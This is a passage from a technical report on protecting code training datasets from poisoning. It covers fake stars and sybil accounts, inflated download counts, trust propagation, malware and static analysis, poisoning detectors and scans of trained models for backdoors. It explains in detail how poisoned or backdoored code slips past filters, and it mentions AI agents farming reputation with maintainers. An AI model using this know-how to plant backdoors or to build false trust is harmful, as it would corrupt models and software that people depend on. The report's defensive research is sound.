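Account age is weak evidence on its own. He and colleagues found that accounts with the lockstep signature had been active for about as long as ordinary accounts that star repositories. The accounts' activity was stronger evidence. About 78% of the accounts in fake star campaigns did almost nothing except give stars, and as a group they rarely filed issues, opened pull requests or commented. But another 15% also uploaded code and created repositories, and some of these accounts were impossible to tell from real users.

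An accepted pull request is stronger evidence than a star, because someone else chose to accept the account's code. *Good Egg*, a tool for project maintainers, scores contributors by the share of their pull requests that maintainers have merged. It displays a notice if an account is less than a year old but does not lower the score. A dataset builder who used this measure would have to ignore merges between unknown accounts, since a poisoner could use one sybil account to accept another's changes.

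AI agents are making this kind of record easier to build. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that emailed the maintainer of PouchDB, a JavaScript database, to offer its help, citing at least six merged pull requests in another project. The security company Socket calls this "reputation farming" and warns that it could enable attacks on important software.

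Some projects have stopped using pull requests. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), agents were opening more than 17 million a month by June 2026, and GitHub now lets maintainers limit pull requests or turn them off. The software company Zed turned them off for its tool Delta, but 33 people had still contributed 570 changes to it by mid-September. A dataset builder who required merged pull requests would reject Delta.

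The projects that depend on a repository are useful evidence if the builder checks who owns them. He and colleagues found 738 packages linked to repositories with fake star campaigns, and about 70% of those packages had no dependents. Most of the packages' owners had evidently not faked dependents, unlike the publishers of npm's sybil packages. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes a similar scheme, and one sign of it was groups of packages that depended on one another in a circle. Such circles would not inflate the count if the builder counted only dependents that belong to established projects.

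A signed commit carries a cryptographic signature showing that the holder of a particular private key approved it, but anyone can create a key for a new account. Signatures don't expose a copied history either, because the original signatures remain valid in the copy. They are more useful for checking commits added after the history was copied. If an author has signed every commit for years and one copy of the project ends with an unsigned commit, the builder has a reason to look for the original.

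Commit dates are easy to fake, but authors cannot change the date on which an outside archive first recorded a repository. GH Archive can supply that date for many projects. It does not store files, so dating the code itself requires an archive that does, and that archive may have copied a file long after it was published.

### Download counts and the fake Privacy Filter

In May 2026 a malicious repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. It imitated Privacy Filter, a tool OpenAI had released in April for finding personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the operators copied the real project's description almost word for word and added a Python file that installed an infostealer on Windows computers. The file began with decoy code, including a dummy model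 and fake training output.

The repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, calls both numbers "almost certainly" inflated, but its published evidence concerns only the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns, such as a first and last name plus three digits. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user who had uploaded six other repositories with nearly the same malware.

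Faking the downloads would have been easy. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that every request for certain files counts as a download of a model. By default, this is a small file that holds the model's settings, and even a request for information about the file counts. One computer could reach 244,000 downloads in 18 hours by sending fewer than four requests a second.

Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, everything one IP address downloads within five minutes counts as one download. One address could add at most 216 downloads in 18 hours, so 244,000 downloads in that time would require about 1,130 addresses.

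None of this shows how many of the fake repository's downloads were artificial. A project at the top of a trending list also attracts real users and automated scanners. The request logs could settle the question, but Hugging Face exports them only to the organisation that published the model, as a paid extra, according to its *Hub documentation*.

Published totals can also change later. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user reported that the all-time count for one Qwen model fell 8.6% in five days in June. A staff member called this a known issue, and nobody in the thread connected it to the May incident. A builder who uses download counts should therefore record the date of the counts and treat them as weak evidence.

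### How trust propagation works

Several of these checks depend on knowing which accounts are established. Trust propagation starts with a few accounts that a person has checked and measures how well the others connect to them. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, developed a version called SybilRank for social networks in which friendships go both ways:

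1. Divide a fixed amount of trust among the checked accounts, called seeds.
2. Have every account split its trust equally among its neighbours, all at the same time. An account's new trust is the sum of what it receives.
3. Repeat this a number of times proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the number of accounts, and then stop.
4. Divide each account's trust by its number of links, and rank the accounts by the result.

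If deg(*u*) is the number of links that account *u* has, the second step gives account *v* the trust

*T*ᵢ(*v*) = Σ *T*ᵢ₋₁(*u*) / deg(*u*),

where the sum covers all of *v*'s neighbours.

Suppose A, B, C and D are real accounts, with links A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D and C–D. X, Y and Z are fake accounts that all link to one another, and D has accepted a link from X. A is the only seed and starts with 108 units of trust.

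| Account | Links | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Final trust per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (real) | 2 | 108 | 0 | 36 | 12 | 24 | 12.0 |
| B (real) | 3 | 0 | 54 | 18 | 36 | 22 | 7.3 |
| C (real) | 3 | 0 | 54 | 18 | 36 | 22 | 7.3 |
| D (real) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 12 | 28 | 9.3 |
| X (fake) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Y (fake) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Z (fake) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |

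Trust can reach the fakes only through D, so after four steps every real account has at least 7.3 units per link and no fake has more than 2. The process must stop early because, if it continued indefinitely, every account would end up with 6 units per link and the ranking would be useless.

Dividing by the number of links stops fakes from climbing the ranking by linking to one another, but they can still climb by linking to real accounts. Cao and colleagues prove that if an attacker has *g* such links, placed at random in a well-connected network of *n* accounts, the number of fakes that outrank real accounts is at most proportional to *g* log *n*. For the 63.9 million accounts in He and colleagues' data, log *n* is about 18. If the constant factor, which the theorem doesn't specify, were 1, 100 links could lift up to about 1,800 fakes above real accounts.

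The method worked well on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Staff inspected samples from the bottom of the ranking and found that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 accounts were fake, compared with only about 5% of the accounts that users reported. Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, because fakes with many real friends ranked much higher.

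### Does GitHub fit the assumption?

SybilRank relies on fake accounts having few links to real ones. In the example, two more such links are enough to rank two fake accounts above two real ones. If B accepts a link from Y and C accepts one from Z, the same four steps give the fake accounts Y and Z 5.4 units per link, while the real accounts B and C get only 4.0.

A fake GitHub account can create such links without anyone's consent, since it can star any public repository and follow any user. Merchants' accounts already star famous projects, so they would be among the best connected on the site if a builder treated every star or follow as a two-way link.

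One remedy is to pass trust only from the account that gives a star or follow to the account that receives it. A fake account would then gain nothing by starring a famous project. It would still gain trust whenever a real user starred its repository or followed it back, and the proof for two-way links would no longer apply. Builders also can't get the necessary data for most projects now that GitHub hides which accounts gave the stars.

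Links that require somebody's judgement, such as merged pull requests, reviews and explicit vouching, fit the assumption better. *Vouch*, by mitchellh, lets a project list the people it trusts and read other projects' lists, which creates a web of trust. The Ghostty terminal project automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. Such lists cover few programmers so far, and Douceur's warning applies to them, because a fake account with the power to vouch can admit other fake accounts.

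Researchers have also adapted trust propagation to networks where fake accounts befriend real users. *Integro* uses account activity to predict which real users are likely to accept fake friends, then gives their links less weight. It ranked users significantly better than SybilRank on Tuenti. The equivalent on GitHub would be to give less weight to maintainers who merge almost any contribution.

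*Friend or Faux* (2020) describes a Facebook system that detects fake accounts partly by how people respond to their friend requests. It can identify new fakes after only a few requests. Rejected pull requests might provide similar evidence, although maintainers also reject plenty of honest work.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods for choosing training data. Among other future work, He et al. suggest studying fake GitHub accounts as a social network.

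### How often a flag is right

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if few repositories have fake stars. Let *p* be the share of repositories with fake stars, *r* the detector's recall (the share of those it catches) and *f* its false-positive rate (the share of honest repositories it flags). The share of flags that are right is then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

StarScout detected 81% of the repositories in the one network on which it was tested. The table below shows what would happen to 10,000 repositories. Nobody has measured StarScout's false-positive rate, so the first two rows assume 1%.

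| Share with fake stars | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.66% | 1% | 1,349 | 83 | 94% |
| 1% | 1% | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 81 | 30 | 73% |

The 16.66% figure is the share of fast-rising repositories that StarScout flagged at the July 2024 peak, not the true share. If the detector caught 81% of true cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the other repositories, the true share would have been (0.1666 − 0.01) / (0.81 − 0.01) ≈ 19.6%, which would raise the precision slightly, to 95%.

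The third row is included because a 1% false-positive rate is probably too pessimistic for established projects. Flagged repositories that were still online in January 2025 made up at most about 0.3% of all repositories with at least 100 stars. False positives can't outnumber flags, so the false-positive rate in that group was probably no higher than about 0.3%.

### Excluding, down-weighting or reviewing

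How precise a detector needs to be depends on what the builder does with a flag. Suppose that keeping a bad repository does harm *H*, that losing a good one costs *V*, and that a flag is right with probability *q*. Excluding flagged repositories is worthwhile if

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*V*.

Exclusion makes sense at 94% precision if the harm is at least about 6% of the value of a good repository, and at 45% precision if the harm is at least 1.2 times that value. It is reasonable for most collections, because most repositories are easy to replace and the builder would lose only 99 of 9,900 honest ones in the second row of the table.

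Fake stars are not evidence that the code is poisoned, so a dataset builder can set a flagged repository's star count to zero instead of removing the repository. Its stars then give it no advantage when the builder chooses between duplicates, and the builder can still use any code found only there.

Reducing how often the model trains on flagged code is less reliable. If an attack on code needed between 100 and 250 poisoned files, like the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, halving the weight of flagged repositories could stop it if that cut the model's encounters with poisoned files from 200 to 100, but not if it cut them from 1,000 to 500.

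Reviewing every flagged repository in a large dataset would take too long. If a detector flagged 1.8% of the roughly 547,000 repositories with at least 100 stars, as in the second row of the table, reviewing the flagged ones for 15 minutes each would take about 2,500 hours. Tuenti's staff could check 200,000 accounts in 570 hours, or about ten seconds each, but nobody can audit a repository that fast.

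Tuenti's method of deciding what to inspect would still be useful. Cao and colleagues divided the bottom of their ranking into bands of 50,000 accounts and had staff inspect 100 from each. A builder could rank repositories by suspicion and sample each band in the same way, then exclude the bands that are nearly all fake, keep those that are nearly all genuine, and use the remaining review time on the bands in between. Socket also uses StarScout to prompt reviews, alerting customers when their software depends on a project with a history of fake stars and leaving the decision to them.

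### New authors, old accounts and stolen ones

Evidence of reputation favours established users. SybilRank mistook new Tuenti users for fakes because they had so few friends, and Cao and colleagues had to postpone judging them. Users in poorly connected communities faced a similar risk, so the researchers placed seeds in each major community. If a dataset builder chose all the seeds from famous English-language projects, programmers who work mainly with others in Brazil or Korea might look suspicious simply because of that choice.

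Thresholds can exclude many such people. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half the models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads. On GitHub, the experiments with star filters suggest that little-known code is valuable for training. Builders should therefore use evidence such as reviews and established dependents to clear a repository of suspicion, but should not reject repositories that lack it.

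For everything else, a builder could limit how many files each unknown source contributes. The limit would have to apply to groups of connected accounts, because with a limit of 20 files per account, the 1,557 accounts in the game-cheat campaign could still contribute 31,140 files. A group limit would prevent that without affecting a lone student's project, but it would be unfair to real communities that the detector mistook for sybil groups, such as a class whose members all star one another's homework.

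Old accounts can also be dangerous. A poisoner can register accounts today and use them in two years, or buy accounts that somebody else has aged. In the attack on the compression tool XZ Utils, discovered in 2024, a contributor spent more than two years earning the maintainers' trust before adding a backdoor. The contributor's merged changes and reviews were real, so a check of past contributions would have made the account look more trustworthy.

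A stolen account is even harder to detect, because its age, friends and history all belong to an honest person, and SybilRank would therefore rank it highly. The builder can look for sudden changes, such as a burst of commits after years of inactivity or an unfamiliar signing key. Using a version of each project from a few months earlier would also give owners time to notice and undo a break-in, but the dataset would lack recent security fixes.

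## Checking what the code does

An attacker can publish bad code from a stolen account with a long, legitimate history, so a dataset builder may also want to examine the code itself. The checks that need the least computation can cover billions of files, but they mostly detect known malware and common mistakes. No published check reliably finds a flaw deliberately planted in a working program.

The table lists the main checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

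| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Use on a billion files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | Known malicious files | New malware, insecure code | Practical |
| Imports and interfaces | Packages and functions that do not exist | Wrong use of real functions | Practical for package names, harder for functions |
| Static analysis | Known insecure patterns | Flaws that no rule describes | Practical with simple pattern matching |
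| Tests in isolation | Crashes and wrong results | Anything the tests do not cover | Only for projects that a machine can build and test |
| Review by a language model | Many flaws, including disguised ones | Some faulty logic; false alarms are also a risk | Possible, but costly |

### Malware scanning

A malware scanner compares each file with signatures, patterns taken from known malicious files. Lozhkov and colleagues used ClamAV, a free scanner, to check the source code, pull requests, notebooks and issues collected to train StarCoder2. They added unofficial signatures from a group called SaneSecurity, except those the group considered likely to cause false alarms. They removed 59,442 of 654 million files (0.009%).

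The flagged files included 13,281 text files, 11,336 HTML files and 10,210 JavaScript files. Python was not among the ten languages with the most hits, and the tenth had 547, so the scan flagged at most 547 Python files. Two of the ten most common signatures were for spam, not malware.

The true share of malicious files could be much higher. The SaneSecurity signatures dated from 16 November 2023, so they could not cover malware identified later. The harmful part of a program may also be in another file. In the fake blockchain application that He and colleagues found, a hidden call ran a second script, which was heavily obfuscated (written to be hard to read) and had the name of an apparently legitimate JavaScript package. A scanner would have little to match in the file that made the call.

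Some tools look for suspicious behaviour instead of known files. *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024) tested six open-source scanners, including Bandit4Mal, which searches Python code for common malware patterns. Malware source code is also common on GitHub. *SourceFinder* (2020) built an archive of 7,504 malware repositories from the site, using a tool that was correct for 89% of the repositories it identified.

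But all these scanners look for code that would harm the computer running it. They are not designed to flag a program that accepts weak passwords, because that is not malware.

### Imports and interfaces

A builder can look up each imported package in a registry, then check that the functions the code calls exist and accept the arguments it gives them. This would catch some of the invented functions in Poison Fountain's output, but not the reversed condition in the Swift example, where every function is real.

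Missing packages are a poor sign of poisoning, since Zhang and colleagues found more unresolved imports in real code than in Poison Fountain's code. Real projects import private packages, old versions of packages and other files from the same project. Looking up a package name takes almost no computing power, but checking a function requires the right version of its package, which a single file often doesn't specify.

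A package that exists may still be dangerous. The campaign that Apiiro tracked began with malicious packages on PyPI, and a check that only confirms imported packages exist would have passed them all.

### Static analysis

Semgrep is one of the faster static analysers. It matches known insecure patterns directly in the source and does not need a complete project, so it suits datasets of separate files. CodeQL can analyse code more deeply, but it often needs code that compiles.

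*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested Semgrep on poisoned data that has no trigger. The attack replaces secure code with an insecure version that does the same job and leaves the task description unchanged. The dataset had 1,610 pairs of descriptions and Python code, and 375 of the descriptions came with both a secure and an insecure version. Semgrep missed some of the insecure code and flagged some of the secure code.

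Some published attacks were designed to avoid analysers, and other poisoned code has no security flaw for them to find. *Train in Vain* applied 33 CodeQL rules to Java programs containing its harmless-looking additions, and the results did not distinguish these programs from clean ones.

Static analysis is still worth running, because it removes many ordinary mistakes that a model would otherwise learn.

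### Running the tests

Tests can reveal faulty logic that the other checks miss. The builder has to run them on an isolated machine with no access to anything valuable, because some malware, such as GitVenom's, runs as soon as someone builds the project.

Most tests check whether a program does its job, and insecure programs usually do. A login page that stores passwords badly still lets the right people in. The publisher normally writes the tests too, so a poisoner can leave out any that would fail.

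*Train in Vain* shows that passing tests can be a poor guide to a file's effect on a model. The researchers made additions to 191 of the 1,908 functions in Apache Commons Lang, a Java library, and the altered library passed all 57,764 of its tests. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100,000 Java functions. Fine-tuning on clean data raised the share of test problems the model solved on the first attempt from 31% to 38%. When 10% of the functions contained the additions, the share fell to 20% instead.

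Many repositories have no tests, or need software and settings that an automated system cannot identify. These problems may limit testing at scale more than computing power does. If building and testing a repository took one minute on one processor core, The Stack v3's 173 million repositories would take about 330 years of core time, or 12 days on 10,000 cores.

### Review by a language model

A language model can read code that nobody can build, and recent models are much better than older models at finding disguised flaws. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) made 300 vulnerable programs covering 15 kinds of flaw, half disguised to evade static analysers and half to evade GPT-4. They first asked each model to list up to three flaws in a program, then asked whether the program contained a specific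 flaw.

| Model | Disguised from analysers: open question | Disguised from analysers: named flaw | Disguised from GPT-4: open question | Disguised from GPT-4: named flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0% | 67.3% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 100% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 99.3% | 88.7% | 100% |

Every program in this test was vulnerable, so a model that answered "yes" to every question about a named flaw would have scored 100%. The test therefore did not measure how often these models would flag sound code. False alarms are a concern because the models in Zhang and colleagues' audit agreed only weakly with human readers.

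The cost is high but not prohibitive for a large company. Yan and colleagues' bills for GPT-5 mini work out to roughly $0.26 to $1.50 per million tokens. At those prices, reviewing a billion files of 1,500 tokens each would cost about $400,000 to $2.2 million. A builder could reduce the cost by reviewing only the files that survive deduplication or those from unknown publishers.

### Detectors for poisoned datasets

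Some detectors look for traces of poisoning instead of security flaws. Ordinary code is repetitive and easy to predict, so an inserted trigger tends to look out of place. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced KillBadCode, which relies on this.

The detector first trains a very simple language model on about 2,000 clean pieces of code. This model predicts each token from the three before it. The detector then deletes one token at a time from each suspect piece and checks whether the rest becomes easier to predict. If *e*(*s*) measures how surprising the simple model finds a piece of code *s*, the score of a token *t* is

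Δ(*t*) = Σ max(0, *e*(*s*) − *e*(*s* without *t*)),

where the sum covers every occurrence of *t* in the dataset. The detector treats the ten highest-scoring tokens as possible triggers and removes every example that contains one.

The scores are added up across files because many harmless tokens look odd in a single file. Suppose that deleting an unusual variable name lowers the surprise by 0.5 in each of three files, while deleting a trigger lowers it by only 0.1 in each of 200. The variable name scores 1.5 in total and the trigger scores 20.

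Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode against five ways of inserting triggers. Two add tokens to the names of functions or variables, two add dead code (code that never runs), and one renames variables. They poisoned 1% of the training examples for four tasks. KillBadCode found every poisoned example in all 20 combinations of trigger and task, but it also removed some clean ones.

| Task | Language | Training examples | Clean examples removed, lowest to highest | Average |
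|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | C | 21,854 | 3.0% to 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Finding copied code | Java | 90,102 | 2.5% to 15.6% | 9.1% |
| Code search | Python | 251,820 | 1.1% to 20.3% | 6.1% |
| Code repair | Java | 46,680 | 0.5% to 3.8% | 2.0% |

These 20 false-positive rates average 6.8%, although the paper's abstract gives 8.30%. Renaming variables caused the most false alarms in every task.

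Removing the flagged examples cut the backdoor's success rate in the code repair task from almost 100% to 3.8%. When the researchers chose more natural-looking triggers, the detector still found about 95% of the poisoned examples in one test and 96% in another. It could miss a trigger that was a very common word, but such a trigger made a weak backdoor because the word also appeared in so much clean code.

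Two older methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, did far worse in the same tests. Both train a model on the suspect data, then look for examples with unusual internal representations in that model. Depending on the task, spectral signatures found an average of 1% to 26% of the poisoned examples, and activation clustering found an average of 17% to 55%.

Detection was much easier in these tests than it would be for a builder. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 1%, whereas 250 poisoned files among 10 million would be 0.0025%, which is 400 times lower. At that rate, ten harmless but unusual tokens might easily score higher than the trigger. Even if the detector found all 250 files, it would also remove about 680,000 good ones at a false-positive rate of 6.8%.

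Other studies also found that small amounts of poisoned data are hard to detect. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) found spectral signatures ineffective at extremely low poisoning rates. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) tested several defences on models that search for existing code and found that attacks with only ten poisoned examples were effectively undetectable.

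KillBadCode also ignores comments, where TrojanPuzzle hides its examples, and it needs a repeated trigger to detect poisoned code. Improta's poison had no such trigger, and neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering could reliably separate it from clean code.

*Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (Tsai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second detector, DePA, which looks for whole lines of dead code. DePA removes each line of a program in turn and measures the perplexity of what is left. A line's score is the average perplexity of all the versions that still contain it. If removing a line makes the program much easier to predict, that line scores higher than the others because its average excludes the lowest value. DePA flags lines that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the program's mean.

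The researchers inserted dead code into 5% of the programs in four Python collections. DePA located the inserted lines within poisoned programs well, with an accuracy of 0.85, but its average F1 score for identifying which programs were poisoned was only 0.28. If it had caught every poisoned program, that score would mean that about five in six of the programs it flagged were clean. The older method it replaced scored 0.09 to 0.14, and flagging every program would have scored about 0.10.

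DePA is also slow. It processed about 88 programs a minute on two graphics cards. At that rate, it would take 14 years to process the 654 million files in StarCoder2's malware scan, even if they were as short as the test programs.

The newest results are discouraging. In 2026, *Train in Vain* tested KillBadCode on a dataset in which 10% of the functions were poisoned, and the detector found only 41% of them. DeCoMa, a tool for removing hidden marks and triggers from code datasets, found 54%. Poisoned functions still made up 7.9% of the remaining data after KillBadCode and 8.2% after DeCoMa.

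Those shares imply heavy losses of clean code. Out of 1,000 functions, 100 were poisoned, and KillBadCode failed to remove 59 of them. If those 59 made up 7.9% of what remained, about 690 of the 900 clean functions were left, a loss of about 24%. The same calculation for DeCoMa gives a loss of about 43%.

### Honest flaws and planted ones

Public code contains many honest mistakes, so finding a flaw does not show that anyone planted it. Schuster and colleagues' GPT-2 model sometimes suggested the obsolete security protocol even before they poisoned the model, presumably because ordinary programmers had used the protocol.

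Suppose 2% of 10 million files contain a certain flaw by accident, and a poisoner adds 250 more files with the same flaw. A perfect analyser would flag 200,250 files, of which only about 0.12% would be planted. The planted flaws may be identical to the accidental ones, because a poisoner can copy a real mistake exactly.

Context makes the judgement harder. Turning off certificate checks is dangerous in a banking application but may be reasonable in a test on the programmer's own computer. A teaching example may include insecure code to explain why it is wrong.

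For many purposes, the builder doesn't need to know the intent. A model can learn a bad habit from honest mistakes as well as planted ones, so it makes sense to remove or repair both. Doing so would affect about 2% of the files in the example. Intent matters when the builder is deciding whether to exclude a publisher's other code, which may contain poison that the analyser missed.

How often a flaw appears across files can be more informative than any single instance of it. If 2% of all files have the flaw, a group of connected accounts with 500 files should have about ten files with it. Sixty would be very unlikely by chance, but could have an innocent cause, such as a bad tutorial that the account owners all followed.

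### Scanning the trained model

The last chance to catch poisoning is after training. Yan and colleagues built CodeScan, a scanner that needs only a model's output, so outsiders can use it on a model whose data and internals are secret. It relies on the fact that a model poisoned to write a particular piece of insecure code will often complete that code when given its first token, even without the trigger.

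The scan works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a kind of flaw and 20 ordinary prompts that should lead to secure code.
2. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of every prompt, and the model continues each one.
3. CodeScan replaces details such as variable names with placeholders, then groups the continuations by structure, one line at a time.
4. If one or two structures stand out, GPT-5 mini checks them for the flaw. If it finds the flaw, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise it tries the next token in the vocabulary.

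To decide whether a structure stands out, CodeScan first looks at the largest group. It keeps that group alone if it has more than five continuations and at least twice as many as the next group. If not, CodeScan calculates the entropy, which measures how evenly the continuations are spread over *K* groups:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share in group *i*. The maximum is log₂ *K*, when all the groups are the same size. CodeScan rejects the token if *H* is above 85% of the maximum, and otherwise keeps the two largest groups.

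| Sizes of the groups | *H* as a share of its maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 4, 4 | Not needed | Keeps the group of 12 |
| 9, 8, 2, 1 | 80% | Keeps the groups of 9 and 8 |
| 7, 6, 4, 3 | 96% | Rejects the token |

Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. The main test used 84 poisoned and 27 clean models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each poisoned model had learned one of three flaws through one of four published attacks, including TrojanPuzzle. CodeScan flagged all 84, but in three cases the code it recovered was not what the attacker had planted. It also wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean models (7.41%). With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be from about 1% to 24%. An average scan took just under an hour.

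BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for ordinary text, wrongly flagged 70% of the clean models. It looks for identical wording across continuations, but harmless code continuations are often identical too. For example, a model that has just written "month" will probably list the months.

A poisoner might try to evade CodeScan by using very little poison. In the researchers' tests on one model, CodeScan recovered the planted code even at poisoning rates too low for the attack to work reliably. When they taught one model three versions of the same flaw, CodeScan found only two, though the third rarely appeared in the model's output.

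CodeScan's main limitation is that the auditor must name the flaw in advance. The researchers also tested it on models they had poisoned during fine-tuning, with at least 1% of the examples poisoned in the main test. Nobody has shown that CodeScan would find a flaw a model learned from a few hundred files during pretraining.

A positive result does not prove poisoning either, because a model can learn the same behaviour from unintentional flaws in its training data. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for backdoors in code models trained on clean data, across 44 combinations of model, task and target output. It found that these models commonly had trigger words that reliably pushed them towards a wrong answer. These natural backdoors were weaker than planted ones but harder to tell apart from normal behaviour. One cause was bias in the training data, where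 a harmless name happened to appear mostly with one answer.

Auditors may eventually be able to use other signs of poisoning. *ToxScreen* (2026), which compares four ways of drawing out hidden behaviour without a clean model for reference, found that some poisoned models had unusual scores on truthfulness tests. Poisoned models also became easier to jailbreak.

A builder that scans its own model can investigate further than an outsider because it can search the training data for the code the scan recovered. Matches spread over thousands of old, unrelated projects would suggest a common mistake. If most matches came from a few dozen new accounts, poisoning would be much more likely.

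## Measuring how well a pipeline resists manipulation

A builder can test the filters before paying to train a model by running harmless test files through a private copy of the pipeline and comparing the results with those for ordinary files. Scanning a finished model reveals a problem only after that money has been spent. Zhang and colleagues and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* both used versions of the private test, without putting test material on a public website. The most useful result is how often training would use the test files, which the removal rate alone does not show.

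### Setting up the test

1. Draw a random sample of ordinary files from the raw collection, before any filtering.
2. Make an altered copy of each one. The change should be harmless but about as large as a poisoner's would be, such as an unusual but correct way to sort a list, with a comment explaining it.
3. Give every file an identifier in a separate log, since a label inside the file could affect the filters.
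4. Invent a repository record for each altered file, with an owner, a creation date and a star count. Some should have no stars and others enough to pass a popularity filter.
5. Run the pipeline once with the originals and once with the altered copies in their place. If both were in the same run, near-duplicate removal would usually discard one of each pair.
6. At every stage, log each file's score, whether it passed and, if not, which rule removed it.
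7. Delete the test copy of the dataset, and check that no altered file has reached the real one.

Altering copies of real files makes the comparison fair. Zhang and colleagues found that Poison Fountain's code files had a median of 130 lines, compared with 66 in The Stack, so a filter that responds to length could treat the two sets differently regardless of the errors.

The test files have to go through deduplication with the full collection, or they will have few copies to match. A separate run should include both originals and clones, with different star counts, to show which copy the pipeline keeps.

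Harmless files cannot test a malware scanner or a security analyser because they contain nothing for it to detect. For those stages, the builder can use flawed programs from published research and keep them on an isolated machine, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends for any external data.

A pipeline that rewrites files needs another check, because a passage altered by an attacker may survive in different words. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested rewriting on text and found that it removed the cruder kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims.

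### What to measure

- The stage survival rate is the share of files reaching a stage that pass it.
- The gap is the originals' survival rate minus the altered files' rate, in percentage points.
- The final weight is the test files' share of all training tokens, after any sampling or repetition.
- The imposed cost is how much more a manipulator has to spend, because of a filter, to get the same number of files into training.

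If a share *p* of attempts succeeds, getting *n* documents into a dataset takes about *n*/*p* attempts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates *p* for comments on web pages. Its authors found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 archived pages, and replaced them with their own text. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the replacements, and the filters kept 5.5% of those, so

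*p* = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

Placing 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts. With automated web advertisements, by contrast, buying more would not help a poisoner, because the text that crawlers extracted did not contain the advertisements' main content.

The number of attempts is a poor measure of an attacker's cost when each attempt is cheap. At the price assumed earlier for AI-written code, a filter that removes nine in ten files adds less than $4 to the cost of getting 250 files through. An audit should therefore also record how many accounts, stars and days of waiting each successful file required.

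### Why multiplying stage rates can mislead

Multiplying the pass rates of separately tested filters gives the pass rate of the whole pipeline only if the filters respond to unrelated features. Suppose a rule and a classifier each accept half of the test files. Multiplying these rates gives a combined pass rate of 25%. The actual rate could be 50% if both filters favour files with many comments and so accept the same half, or perhaps zero if the rule rejects long files and the classifier favours them.

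Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case with pages from Iocaine, a crawler tarpit. DCLM-baseline's classifier accepted 89.7% of the pages when it scored them directly, but in the full pipeline, earlier stages removed every page before it reached the classifier. Testing the classifier alone would have greatly underestimated the pipeline's resistance to Iocaine.

Stage rates do multiply correctly if each one covers only the files that survived the stage before. In the comment experiment, rules kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of the rest, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained:

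0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 5.5%.

But these rates apply only to that sequence of filters. Without the language filters, the classifier would receive a different mixture of pages and might accept a different share. A builder who changes one stage should therefore run the whole pipeline again. Running the later filters on files that an earlier one rejected also helps show which filters reject the same files.

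### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A builder collects 100 million ordinary files and adds 5,000 tidy, varied test files, which appear to come from 250 accounts with 20 files each. Every file has 1,000 tokens.

| After this stage | Ordinary files | Test files | Test files' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 100,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.005% |
| Licence and age rules | 80,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.006% |
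| Near-duplicate removal | 40,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.010% |
| Form rules | 38,000,000 | 3,800 | 0.010% |
| Quality classifier | 9,500,000 | 1,900 | 0.020% |

The builder then trains five times on the files with the highest quality scores and once on the others. The high-scoring group contains 20% of the remaining ordinary files but 60% of the remaining test files. Training therefore uses ordinary files

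1,900,000 × 5 + 7,600,000 × 1 = 17,100,000

times, and test files

1,140 × 5 + 760 × 1 = 6,460

times. The test files supply about 0.038% of the training tokens. The pipeline removed 62% of them, yet their share of the data rose more than sevenfold.

The next table shows what would happen if the builder made one change and kept the total amount of training the same.

| Single change | Assumed effect | Uses of test files | Ordinary files lost |
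|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,460 | – |
| Stricter form rules | Remove another 10% of both kinds | 6,460 | 10% |
| Static analysis | Removes 30% of test files and 3% of ordinary ones | About 4,660 | 3% |
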